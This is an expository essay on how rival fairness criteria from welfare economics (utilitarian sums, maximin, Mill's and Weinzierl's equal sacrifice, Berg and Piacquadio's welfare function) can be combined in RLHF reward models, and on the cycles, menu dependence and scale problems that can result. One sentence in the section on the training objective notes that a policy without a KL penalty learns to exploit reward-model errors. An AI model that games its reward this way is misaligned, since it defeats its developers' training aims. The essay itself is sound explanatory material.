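# Combining rival fairness criteria in reward models, and the inconsistencies that can result

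## What is being combined, and where does it enter training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers first use those judgements to train a reward model, a function that scores outputs in place of the human judges. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of several stages in training current models, the stage that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to write down.

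The judges, and the people who later use the model, do not all want the same thing. Anyone who trains on a single score therefore adopts a rule, intentionally or not, for trading one stakeholder's interests against another's. (A stakeholder is any person or group whose interests or values the training objective counts.) Welfare economists have long studied such rules, usually with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual utilities (numbers for how well each person fares) into one number for ranking options. The best-known formula adds the utilities. An older idea, from the theory of taxation, requires everyone to give up the same amount. Both have some appeal, so it is natural to want to combine them, but criteria that each rank options consistently can give an inconsistent ranking when combined.

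### From comparisons to a policy

The raw data for a reward model are pairs of outputs to the same prompt $x$, with a label for the one that a judge chose. The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice. It puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

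where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. To fit the model, the developer minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons. If 75% of judges choose $y_1$ over $y_2$, and nothing else constrains the two scores, the best-fitting lead is $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

Only differences in score affect the probabilities because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. This matters when comparing one group's scores with another's. The formula is the same as the binary logit model of choice in economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) makes that connection and adds that fitting the model to pooled comparisons from judges who disagree already amounts to an aggregation rule.

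Practitioners call the language model under training the policy. They train it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second penalizes drift from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy. Without the penalty, as Rawat describes, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors and gets high scores with degenerate text.

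The best policy under this objective produces each output with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. How often it produces the higher-scoring of two outputs therefore depends on the size of the gap between their scores, so two fairness formulas that agree on every ranking can still train different policies.

(Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Rawat argues that it inherits the same aggregation problem, since it only replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one.)

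### Where a fairness rule can enter

A developer can write a fairness rule into the reward model's loss. The ordinary loss averages over comparisons, so a group that supplied 90% of the labels gets 90% of the weight. The developer could instead weight the groups equally, minimise the loss of whichever group the model predicts worst, or add a penalty for unequal losses. All of these equalise how well the model predicts each group's choices, but the trained policy can still give a group outputs it dislikes even when the reward model predicts that group's choices almost perfectly.

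Another option is to fit a separate reward model $r_i$ for each group, combine them with a formula, $R = W(r_1, \dots, r_n)$, and train the policy on $R$. This is the closest match to welfare economics, because $W$ is a social welfare function that takes learned rewards in place of utilities, which may or may not be a valid substitution. $W$ could be a sum or a minimum. Rawat cites MaxMin-RLHF as a method that makes an egalitarian choice like the minimum explicit. $W$ could also be a hybrid, like the loss function that the tax economist Matthew Weinzierl uses to combine total welfare and equal sacrifice.

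The rule can also set the weights at each training step. The policy trains on $\sum_i w_i r_i$, and the developer changes the $w_i$ during training, for instance by raising the weight of the group that the current policy serves worst. If the weights never change, this is only a weighted sum and belongs with the joining formulas. If they depend on how training is going, a single fixed formula may not describe what the whole run maximises.

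### Three criteria

The utilitarian criterion ranks options by the sum of everyone's utility. Endriss (2010) calls it a pure efficiency criterion in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, an introduction for computer scientists. In Endriss's example, it ranks an allocation that gives one person 101 and another 0 above one that gives each of them 50.

The maximin criterion ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person, whoever that is, and ignores everyone else's utility. Among three people, the utilities (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) tie because the minimum is 1 in both, although two people do better under the first and nobody does worse. The leximin refinement breaks such ties by comparing the utility of the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

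The equal-sacrifice criterion comes from John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*. Mill argued that equality in taxation means each person's share of the cost should cause them the same inconvenience as everyone else's share causes them. In practice, he proposed exempting an income just large enough for the necessities of life, say £50 a year, and taxing income above that at a flat rate. At 10%, someone with £60 would pay £1 and someone with £1,000 would pay £95.

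Mill also claimed that equal sacrifice minimizes total sacrifice, but this fails in simple cases. If he were right, one rule would serve both aims and there would be nothing to combine. Suppose utility is the logarithm of income, two people earn 100 and 25, and the state needs 50. Under equal sacrifice, each pays 40% and loses 0.51 in utility, for a total loss of 1.02. Taking the whole 50 from the richer person reduces the total loss to 0.69, so the two aims require different taxes.

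Using the criterion outside taxation requires benchmark utility levels from which to measure sacrifices. If person $i$ has benchmark $b_i$ and ends up with utility $u_i$, the sacrifice is $b_i - u_i$, and the criterion favours options in which everyone's sacrifice is the same and, given that, as small as possible. Mill's taxpayers have a natural benchmark in their position before the tax, but AI training has no such obvious one. A developer might use the utility each group would get from a model trained only on that group's comparisons, or the utility the group gets from the starting model, and these could give quite different sacrifices.

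### A running example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Two stakeholders have benchmark utilities of 20 and 8, and the three options can be thought of as three ways for a model to respond to the same request. A negative sacrifice is a gain over the benchmark. The gap is the difference between the two stakeholders' sacrifices, and a smaller gap is better under the equal-sacrifice criterion.

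| Option | Utilities | Sum | Minimum | Sacrifices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (21, 2) | 23 | 2 | (−1, 6) | 7 |
| B | (10, 10) | 20 | 10 | (10, −2) | 12 |
| C | (13, 6) | 19 | 6 | (7, 2) | 5 |

The utilitarian criterion ranks the options A-B-C, maximin ranks them B-C-A, and equal sacrifice ranks them C-A-B. Each option comes first once, second once and last once. C has the most equal sacrifices but also the largest total sacrifice (9, against 5 for A and 8 for B). Minimising total sacrifice against a fixed benchmark is equivalent to the utilitarian criterion.

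The choice of criterion would change which response a trained policy favors. If the starting model produces A, B and C equally often and $\beta$ is 2, a policy trained on the sum produces A about 74% of the time. A policy trained on the minimum produces B about 87% of the time, and one trained to keep the gap small, with minus the gap as the score, produces C about 72% of the time. Scale also matters, because doubling every sum raises A's share from 74% to 94% without changing any ranking.

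### What comparing people requires

All three criteria compare utility between people, but they do not all need the same kind of comparison. The sum only needs gains and losses to be comparable, so people's utilities must share a unit but not a zero. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call this cardinal unit comparability: one may replace each $u_i$ by $a_i + b u_i$, with a different $a_i$ for each person, as long as the positive number $b$ is the same for all. This should also be enough for equal sacrifice, provided that each person's benchmark is transformed in the same way as their utility, because a sacrifice is a difference between the two.

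Maximin requires comparing people's utility levels to identify who is worst off, but it doesn't require measuring intensities. Endriss notes that applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utilities leaves the maximin ranking unchanged.

In the example, adding 10 to all of the second stakeholder's utilities, including the benchmark, raises the sums to 33, 30 and 29 and leaves the gaps at 7, 12 and 5, so neither of those rankings changes. The minima become 12, 10 and 13, and maximin now ranks the options C-A-B. Multiplying the second stakeholder's original numbers by three instead changes all three rankings. A developer who mixes maximin with either of the other criteria therefore needs both a common unit and a common zero, which Blackorby and colleagues call cardinal full comparability.

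Reward models do not by themselves make scores comparable across groups. A group's fitted scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding a constant to one group's scores does not change a ranking of outputs by their sum across groups, but it can change a ranking by their minimum. It is also doubtful that the groups' scores share a unit. If 90% of the labels in one group favour an output, its Bradley-Terry lead is 2.20; if 60% of the labels in another group favour it, the lead is 0.41. The second group may care less, label less carefully, or disagree more among its members, and the fitted scores would be the same in each case. Rawat similarly holds that preference optimisation is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation.

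So somebody has to choose a zero and a unit before learned rewards can serve as utilities, because the comparisons alone do not determine them. This worry goes back at least to Mill, who doubted that anyone could say, with the certainty a legislator needs, whether a person with £10,000 a year cares less about £1,000 than a person with £1,000 cares about £100. The running example assumes that the two stakeholders' numbers share a zero and a unit.

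### Kinds of inconsistency

"Inconsistent" can mean several things, and a mixture can be guilty of one and innocent of the rest.

A *cycle* is a ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the example, letting the three criteria vote on each pair produces one, with every result decided two to one: A beats B (on sum and gap), B beats C (on sum and minimum), and C beats A (on minimum and gap). This is Condorcet's paradox of majority voting, with criteria in place of voters. Rules that combine the criteria pair by pair risk such cycles, but a formula that assigns each option one fixed number cannot produce them, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

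Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises the problem. It shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking can at once accept every possible set of rankings, always return a complete ranking without cycles, respect unanimity, rank any two options only by how the inputs rank those two, and avoid making one input a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* extends the result from voters to a single decision maker with several criteria, which is the case here. The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. For preferences, Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information about people's well-being the most promising way to avoid the impossibility. By inference, the analogue for criteria would be an exchange rate that states how much total welfare one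 would give up to narrow the gap by one unit.

*Menu dependence* means that adding or removing a third option changes the order of two others. The Borda count, which gives options points for rank and adds them up, has this problem. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, A, B and C tie at 6 points across the three criteria. If C is removed, and first place now earns two points and second place one, A scores 5 and B scores 4, even though nothing about A or B has changed.

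A *breach of the Pareto principle* occurs when one option is better for someone and worse for no one, but doesn't rank higher. Maximin mildly breaches the principle when it ties (1, 7, 8) with (1, 3, 5). Equal sacrifice can breach it more seriously. If we add an option D with utilities (12, 0) to the example, both sacrifices are 8 and the gap is zero, so the criterion ranks D first, although both stakeholders would be better off with C. No such conflict arises among A, B and C, since switching between any two of them helps one stakeholder and hurts the other.

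The remaining kind of inconsistency is a plan that is reversed over time. A rule selects one plan at the outset and a different one halfway through, even though everything has gone as expected. Suppose that the stakeholders are at C, with utilities (13, 6), and that the plan must still impose a further burden of 4. If sacrifices are measured from the original benchmark, putting the whole burden on the second stakeholder is better: the sacrifices become 7 and 6, a gap of 1, whereas an even split would make them 9 and 4, a gap of 5. But if the developer resets the benchmark to (13, 6) after the first step, the even split has a gap of zero and the original plan has a gap of 4.

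## How can total welfare and equal sacrifice share one loss function?

Two criteria can be added together only if each assigns a number to every option. The sum of utilities does this, but equal sacrifice, as tax theorists have mostly used it, identifies only a best arrangement and doesn't rank the others. The running example ranked the options by the gap between sacrifices, but that ranking violates the Pareto principle because it puts option D above option C.

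*The Promise of Positive Optimal Taxation* (Weinzierl, 2012) fills in the ranking more carefully. It gives each criterion a loss function, which measures how far an outcome departs from the best outcome by that criterion. A planner then minimises a weighted sum of the losses.

### Two targets and two losses

In Weinzierl's model, people differ in their ability to earn, and the state has to raise a fixed amount of revenue. He first finds each criterion's target, the best allocation the economy's resources allow. The utilitarian target has the highest total utility. To find the equal-sacrifice target, he starts from the utilities people would have without taxes and lowers everyone's by the same amount, just enough to pay for public spending.

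The targets ignore a constraint that the final policy must respect. A real tax authority observes incomes but not abilities, so an able person can always choose to earn less and pay a less able person's tax. The targets assume that the authority can see ability, which usually puts them out of reach. Weinzierl does this on purpose. Suppose the targets assumed instead that the authority could see only gender. Height is correlated with gender, so this choice would affect how a tax on height compares with a tax on race, and assuming some other visible trait would affect the comparison differently. He sees no principled way to pick the trait. (Targets that moved with the available options would also make the ranking menu-dependent.)

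The planner minimises

$$L = (1-\alpha)\sum_i p_i\,(U_i^{\text{util}} - U_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i p_i\, V_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the population share of type $i$, $U_i$ is that type's actual utility and $\alpha$ is the weight on equal sacrifice. The first sum is the utilitarian loss. Because the target utilities $U_i^{\text{util}}$ are fixed, minimising it is the same as maximising total utility. The second sum is the equal-sacrifice loss, with

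$$V_i = \begin{cases} \big[\lambda\,(U_i^{\text{ES}} - U_i)\big]^{\rho} & \text{if } U_i \le U_i^{\text{ES}},\\[4pt] -\big[\delta\,(U_i - U_i^{\text{ES}})\big]^{\theta} & \text{if } U_i > U_i^{\text{ES}}. \end{cases}$$

The top line applies to people who end up below the equal-sacrifice target. The parameter $\lambda$ scales the penalty for their shortfall, and $\rho$, which must exceed 1, makes the penalty grow faster than the shortfall. At $\rho = 2$, doubling the shortfall quadruples the penalty. The bottom line gives some credit for people who end up above the target. The parameter $\delta$ scales this credit and must be smaller than $\lambda$, and $\theta$, which is at most 1, can make the credit grow more slowly as the gain gets larger. At $\delta = 0$ there is no credit, so by this loss alone no gain to one person, however large, makes up for pushing another below the target.

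The design satisfies at least a weak form of the Pareto principle. If everyone does at least as well under one allocation as under another, the first allocation's loss cannot be higher. With $\delta = 0$, the equal-sacrifice loss can stay the same when someone gains and nobody is harmed, but the utilitarian term breaks the tie as long as it has some weight.

Weinzierl also wants the loss to have a kink at the target. He argues that with a smooth function, moving a tiny amount of utility from one person to another would make no difference to the loss, which conflicts with the point of equal sacrifice. But his formula doesn't produce the kink he describes. Because $\rho$ exceeds 1, the first small shortfall adds almost nothing to the loss. With the values in his two-type example ($\lambda = 20$, $\rho = 2$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$), a shortfall of 0.001 adds 0.0004 to the loss, while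 a gain of 0.001 subtracts 0.0005. So a small enough move away from equal sacrifice lowers the equal-sacrifice loss, which his own conditions are supposed to rule out. The error is tiny in practice, since transfers above 0.00125 raise the loss. Setting $\delta = 0$ removes the error but also the kink, because the function is then flat on both sides of the target. Either way, the first step away from equal sacrifice adds little or nothing to the loss, so a planner who puts any weight on total welfare will normally take it if the policy constraints allow.

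### Two kinds of worker

The two-type example has two equally large groups, one earning 10 per unit of effort and the other 50. Everyone's utility is $2(1 - 1/\sqrt{c}) - \tfrac{1}{3}\ell^3$, where $c$ is consumption and $\ell$ is effort. There is no public spending, so the equal-sacrifice target is the economy without taxes. The weight on equal sacrifice is 0.20. Weinzierl reports that the planner redistributes some income, but much less than a utilitarian planner would.

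Solving the example gives the numbers below. The third row changes $\lambda$ from 20 to 10 and keeps everything else the same.

| Objective | Utility, less able | Utility, more able | Transfer per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice (no taxes) | 1.13 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Mixture, weight 0.20, λ = 20 | 1.27 | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| Mixture, weight 0.20, λ = 10 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 6.8 |
| Utilitarian, ability hidden | 1.46 | 1.48 | 11.1 |
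| Utilitarian target, ability visible | 1.54 | 1.42 | 16.9 |

The last row shows a well-known problem with the utilitarian criterion. A utilitarian planner who could observe ability would equalise consumption but make more able people work harder, leaving them worse off than everyone else. Adding equal sacrifice to the loss function moves the planner away from this outcome.

Halving $\lambda$ roughly doubles the transfer, although the planner still gives equal sacrifice a weight of "20%". Weinzierl acknowledges that he had no direct empirical guidance for choosing $\lambda$, $\rho$ and $\theta$.

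### What people chose

Weinzierl then asked whether anyone holds a mixed view. In November 2012 he posted a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and 381 respondents in the United States completed it for $2 each. They saw eight types of household, with pre-tax incomes from $6,205 to $476,167, and read that all would work equally hard without taxes. Acting as policymakers, they ranked tax systems from best to worst. A bar chart for each system showed incomes before and after tax, with average tax rates. Every system raised enough revenue and accounted for people changing how much they work.

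In the first question, 42% chose the utilitarian policy and the rest chose the equal-sacrifice policy. Respondents then ranked a wider set of seven.

| Policy | Weight on equal sacrifice | Average tax, poorest fifth | Average tax, richest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | – | −895% | 81% |
| Utilitarian | 0 | −731% | 79% |
| Mixture | 0.033 | −504% | 59% |
| Mixture | 0.10 | −345% | 45% |
| Mixture | 0.20 | −260% | 35% |
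| Equal sacrifice | 1 | 14% | 12% |
| Same payment from everyone | – | 97% | 2% |

The three mixtures received 48% of the top rankings, compared with 10% for the purely utilitarian policy, 9% for maximin and about 20% for pure equal sacrifice.

People tend to avoid extremes in surveys, which could explain some of this. Weinzierl tried to guard against it by splitting the seven policies into two menus of four, with the 0.10 mixture at the end of the range in both. He also asked directly how the sacrifice from taxes should be distributed. A third of respondents wanted it equal, 48% chose an intermediate distribution, and 19% wanted the poor to bear none. When he repeated the survey with the answers in random order, the middle answer fell to 39% but was still the most popular. In the original survey, respondents who said they wanted equal sacrifice put the equal-sacrifice policy first more than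 twice as often as those who wanted a less equal distribution, although Weinzierl had not told them that the two were connected.

The sample was not representative, and Weinzierl calls the evidence far from definitive. Opinions varied by group. Mixtures were the top choice of 57% of left-leaning respondents but only 29% of right-leaning ones, who preferred pure equal sacrifice. Among respondents with low economic status as adults, 31% ranked the utilitarian or maximin policy first, and 28% ranked a mixture first.

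A bigger problem is that respondents were choosing between tax rates, and someone might like a 35% top rate for reasons unrelated to sacrifice, as Weinzierl acknowledges. The utilitarian policy was also extreme, with a transfer to the poorest fifth worth more than seven times their earnings, partly because he assumed that taxes barely change how much people work. He argues that this assumption favours the utilitarian policy, because redistribution then does little to reduce total earnings. But it may have had the opposite effect if the numbers it produced put respondents off.

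He answers the worry that equal sacrifice merely stands in for "less redistribution" by pointing to tagging, which means taxing people by traits that predict earning ability, such as height, gender or race. The utilitarian criterion favours tagging because it raises money from people likely to be able, without discouraging work. Equal sacrifice counts against it because two equally able people would pay different amounts. In a simulation with US wage data, tall white men paid an extra 10.5% of their income under the utilitarian criterion, but only 0.8% when equal sacrifice had a weight of 0.20. That weight lowered the highest average tax rate only from 53% to 47%. So the mixture can explain, as neither criterion can alone, why a country redistributes a lot through income taxes but does not tax height.

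### The weight depends on the scale

To apply the method to options A, B and C, we fix (16, 4) as the equal-sacrifice target. At this target, the two stakeholders each give up 4 from their benchmarks of 20 and 8, respectively. We assume that the target is feasible in principle but that none of the three responses achieves it. The utilitarian loss is the highest available sum, 23, minus the option's own sum. The equal-sacrifice loss is the sum of squared shortfalls below the target, which corresponds to $\rho = 2$, $\delta = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$.

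| Option | Utilities | Utilitarian loss | Shortfalls | Equal-sacrifice loss, λ = 1 | Equal-sacrifice loss, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (21, 2) | 0 | (0, 2) | 4 | 400 |
| B | (10, 10) | 3 | (6, 0) | 36 | 3,600 |
| C | (13, 6) | 4 | (3, 0) | 9 | 900 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the combined losses are $4\alpha$ for A, $3 + 33\alpha$ for B and $4 + 5\alpha$ for C. A is best at every weight, even though C came first when the gap measured equal sacrifice. The gap penalizes A because the first stakeholder does so well, whereas the new loss ignores anything above the target and penalizes A only because the second stakeholder is 2 short. Both are reasonable readings of the same principle, but here the choice between them matters more than the weight.

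The new loss fixes the problem with option D, whose utilities of (12, 0) fall 4 short for each stakeholder. D's equal-sacrifice loss is 32, well above C's 9.

The weight does decide the order of B and C. They tie when $3 + 33\alpha = 4 + 5\alpha$, which gives $\alpha = 1/28$. B ranks higher below that weight, and C ranks higher above it. With $\lambda = 10$, every equal-sacrifice loss is 100 times as large, and the tie moves to $\alpha = 1/2701$. At a weight of 1%, B therefore ranks above C on the original scale but below it when $\lambda = 10$.

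The same thing can happen to the winning option. If a response with utilities of exactly (16, 4) became available, it would replace A as the best option at any weight above 3/7 with $\lambda = 1$, or above 3/403 with $\lambda = 10$.

When $\delta = 0$, the ranking depends on $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ only through the product $\lambda^{\rho}\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. In the survey, $\lambda$ was 10 and $\rho$ was 2. If $\lambda$ were 1 instead, the same tax policy that Weinzierl labels 0.20 would need a weight of 25/26, or about 0.96, and the 0.10 policy would need about 0.92. The survey shows which tax schedules Americans liked, but it doesn't establish that they are 80% or 90% utilitarian, because those percentages depend on how Weinzierl scaled the losses.

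The unit of utility matters too. If we double every utility and the target, the utilitarian losses double but the squared shortfalls quadruple, and B and C now tie at $\alpha = 1/55$. This implies that a developer who applied this method to learned rewards would have the same problem whenever the reward scale changed. Retraining a reward model so that its scores spread out more would shift the balance towards equal sacrifice, even if $\alpha$ stayed the same.

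### One criterion instead of a sum of two

The economists Kristoffer Berg and Paolo Piacquadio look for a single ranking, rather than a sum of losses, that respects efficiency and gives priority to people who make larger sacrifices. Their paper *The Equal-Sacrifice Social Welfare Function with an Application to Optimal Income Taxation* (2020) starts with axioms, conditions that the ranking should satisfy, and works out which formulas satisfy them all. Berg's *Fair and Efficient Taxation* (2021) gives a full version of the argument.

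Three of the axioms are general. *Efficiency* is the Pareto principle. Under *inequality aversion*, a blend of two equally good allocations is better than either. Under *separability*, people whose situation is the same in two allocations do not affect the comparison between them. Together these axioms imply that social welfare is a sum of functions of individual utility, but each person may have a different function.

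The other three deal with sacrifice. They apply to pairs of people who work exactly as much as they would without taxes, and they compare what the two consume:

- *Tax solidarity*: if one person already consumes less than they would without taxes, and another consumes more, a further transfer from the first to the second cannot improve matters.
- *Fair burden*: if the person with the higher no-tax income gives up less than the other person, shifting more of the burden onto the other person cannot improve matters.
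- *Fair reward*: if the person with the higher no-tax income has already ended up with less consumption than the other person, taking still more from them for the other's benefit cannot improve matters.

Berg and Piacquadio prove that a ranking satisfies all six axioms exactly when it belongs to what they call the family of equal-sacrifice social welfare functions. In this family, the value of a little extra consumption for a person, when they work their no-tax hours, is higher the larger their sacrifice. The simplest member measures sacrifice as a proportion of no-tax consumption:

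$$W = \sum_i \bar{c}_i^{\,\gamma}\,\frac{e_i^{\,1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma > 0 .$$

Here $\bar{c}_i$ is what person $i$ would consume without taxes. Equivalent consumption, $e_i$, is the consumption that would make the person as well off as they are now if they worked their no-tax hours. It lets the formula account for changes in work without overriding people's own preferences. At $\gamma = 1$ the formula becomes $\sum_i \bar{c}_i \ln e_i$. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on equalizing sacrifices relative to total consumption.

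In the earlier tax example, two people have incomes of 100 and 25, the state needs 50, and we assume that neither person changes how much they work. Under the formula, each pays 40%, whatever the value of $\gamma$. If the state instead took all 50 from the richer person, they would have 50 left and the poorer person would still have 25. At $\gamma = 1$, the richer person's welfare weight (the value of a small gain to them relative to the same gain to someone else) would then be twice the poorer person's, because the richer person has lost half of their consumption and the poorer person has lost nothing. A utilitarian with logarithmic utility would instead give the poorer person twice the richer person's weight. Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva start from such weights instead of deriving them from a formula.

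#### Their criticism of the loss method

Berg argues that earlier attempts to turn equal sacrifice into a full ranking, including Weinzierl's, give priority to the wrong people. Minimising the sum of sacrifices is the utilitarian criterion, which favours whoever would gain the most utility from an extra dollar. Squaring the sacrifices before summing them, or applying another convex function, gives some priority to the people with the largest sacrifices. But Berg holds that unless the convexity is infinite, the result can still depart from equal sacrifice without an efficiency gain to justify it.

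For example, suppose utility is logarithmic and the equal-sacrifice target is consumption of 60 and 15, but tax distortions leave only 60 to share. The allocation (48, 12) gives equal utility shortfalls of 0.22, and their squares sum to 0.100. The allocation (46, 14) gives unequal shortfalls of 0.27 and 0.07, but their squares sum to only 0.075. Weinzierl's loss therefore ranks (46, 14) as better, while Berg and Piacquadio's formula, with no-tax consumption of 100 and 25, ranks (48, 12) as better.

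Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what one holds fixed. The two allocations contain the same total consumption, so by that measure there is no efficiency gain. But (46, 14) has the higher total utility, and among outcomes with the same total utility below the target, the sum of squared shortfalls is smallest when the shortfalls are equal. The criticism is strongest for taxation, where there is money to divide. It applies less clearly to reward models, where a response gives each stakeholder some level of utility and there may be no common resource to transfer.

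#### What taxes it recommends

Berg and Piacquadio simulated the best US income tax under each criterion, using the 2007 income distribution and assuming that the state needs 30% of the income people would earn without taxes. Under their utilitarian baseline, which includes some extra aversion to inequality, the best marginal tax rates were above 60% and up to 80%. With proportional sacrifice and $\gamma = 1$, the rates were about 20 percentage points lower, roughly in line with combined federal and Californian taxes. With a progressive measure of sacrifice, which requires a larger share from people with higher incomes, the rates were only about 8 points below the utilitarian baseline.

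Although the proportional criterion opposes redistribution away from the no-tax position, it still gave net subsidies to the poorest 15% or so, compared with 35% under the utilitarian baseline. Berg and Piacquadio (2022) explain in *Fairness and Paretian Social Welfare Functions* that an extra dollar does more for the well-being of people on the lowest incomes who have cut back their work, and at moderate values of $\gamma$ this outweighs the concern for equal sacrifice. The subsidies disappear as $\gamma$ becomes very large.

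The 2022 paper also makes the benchmark adjustable, through a parameter $\theta$ (unrelated to Weinzierl's) that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, people fully deserve the earning power that their wages give them, and the criterion is equal sacrifice. At 1, they deserve none of the difference between their own wage and the median, and the criterion is a generalised form of the utilitarian one. The compromise between the two principles therefore now depends on a judgement about what people deserve instead of a weight on losses.

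That judgement is controversial. The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that income before tax is not well defined without a state to uphold property rights, and that nobody has a moral right to it. Berg replies that income before tax is at least well defined inside an economic model, that the benchmark could be a minimal state, and that the moral question remains open. Weinzierl uses the same no-tax starting point and has a similar problem. He imagines that public goods cost nothing, which makes zero sacrifice possible, then divides their actual cost so that everyone loses the same utility.

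#### Applying it to the running example

Berg and Piacquadio's theorem concerns consumption and work, so it doesn't justify using the formula on utilities from a reward model. As an experiment, we can still substitute the benchmarks of 20 and 8 for $\bar{c}_i$ and the stakeholders' utilities for $e_i$. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the ranking is the utilitarian A-B-C. At $\gamma = 1$ it is A-C-B, and at $\gamma = 2$ it is C-B-A. Unlike the weight in Weinzierl's method, $\gamma$ can make C rank first.

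Doubling all the utilities and benchmarks changes none of these rankings, so a given $\gamma$ keeps its meaning when the common unit changes. But the formula uses proportions, so it needs a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to the second stakeholder's utilities and benchmark changes the ranking at $\gamma = 2$ from C-B-A to A-C-B. Weinzierl's losses would not change, since they depend only on differences. Learned rewards, unlike consumption, have no natural zero, so this requirement is a real disadvantage for reward models.

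### Do the two values share a unit?

The journal version, *The promise of positive optimal taxation* (Weinzierl, 2014), presents the loss functions as a way to put criteria such as total welfare and equal treatment on a common scale. One might object that these are different kinds of value, and that adding them is like adding a length to a weight. Weinzierl takes this objection seriously, noting that philosophers have long doubted whether theories that judge outcomes can be compared with theories about rights and rules.

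Weinzierl defends the method partly by arguing that people already make these trade-offs. His earlier paper, *Why do we Redistribute so Much but Tag so Little?* (2012), cites experiments by Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey, whose subjects preferred compromises and were willing to give up some of one principle for more of another. He also grants that specifying the loss functions takes judgement and that some people may reject them altogether. In his view, the method is only as good as the match between the losses and the priorities of the principles they represent.

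This answers part of the objection. The loss functions give both criteria a number for every option, but they don't determine how to trade one number off against the other. Somebody still has to choose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, and the tie between B and C shows that neither means much alone. The objection is therefore right about the weights, and "equal sacrifice counts for 20%" is not a meaningful statement of anyone's values.

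The trade-off itself can still be meaningful. Suppose a developer judges that C, with utilities (13, 6), is exactly as good as a response with utilities (10, 12). Compared with C, that response has 3 more units of total welfare but leaves the first stakeholder twice as far below the target. The developer can make this judgement without deciding whether welfare and fairness share a unit, and the judgement determines the weight. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ must be 1/10, and if $\lambda$ is 10, $\alpha$ must be 1/901. Both pairs of values give identical rankings. This suggests that a developer using such a mixture should first settle some comparisons like this one, calculate the weight from them, and recalculate it whenever the reward scale changes.

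The reply has less force against someone who would not trade equal treatment for any gain in welfare. Robert Nozick, for example, held that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, and a person with that view might refuse to name any response exactly as good as C. On a fixed list of options, a high enough weight on equal sacrifice can imitate strict priority. With $\lambda = 1$, any weight above 1/28 ranks A, B and C as their equal-sacrifice losses alone would. But if the weight is less than 1, a large enough gain in total welfare will outweigh any given shortfall. Berg and Piacquadio's criterion makes a similar compromise at any finite $\gamma$, so it wouldn't satisfy this critic either.

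## When does a combined score rank options inconsistently?

Weinzierl's loss function and Berg and Piacquadio's formula each give every option a single number, so neither can produce a cycle. The same is true of any formula that gives each option a single number, however it combines the criteria.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, list conditions under which one continuous score represents a social ranking. If everyone is better off under one option, it must rank higher. Small changes in utility must not reverse a strict ranking. The order of two options must not depend on what people would get under other options, except for at most one reference point. A fixed benchmark like (20, 8) meets the last condition, but one that changes with the list of options doesn't.

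A ranking can also be consistent when no single score per option can represent it. Leximin never cycles, but when utilities vary continuously, no real-valued score can reproduce its ranking, because the second-worst-off person affects the ranking only when the worst-off people in two options have exactly equal utility.

Ruling out cycles is a fairly weak guarantee, because a score can still fall when someone gains and nobody loses. Some methods also look like a single score but are not one, because an option's number changes when other options are added or removed.

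### Letting the criteria vote

A developer who can't decide how to trade one criterion off against another might compare the options in pairs and choose the one that does better on most criteria. In the running example, this gives the cycle already described, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three criteria. If the developer compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on the starting pair. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

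A reward model trained on these votes would hide the problem. Suppose the developer labels each pair by majority vote and fits a Bradley-Terry model. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. If the pair A and B appears twice as often as each of the others, the best-fitting scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. The model then ranks A above C, although C won every comparison between them, only because the developer sampled the pair A and B more often.

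A majority vote across the criteria ignores the size of each lead, which might have settled the choice. Here, A beats B by 3 on the sum and by 5 on the gap, while B beats A by 8 on the minimum. One could take the cycle to mean that the criteria leave the choice open, in which case the options should get equal scores. But the developer needs a score for training anyway, so it seems better to decide how much a point on each criterion is worth relative to the others, and to justify that decision.

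### Penalising unequal sacrifice

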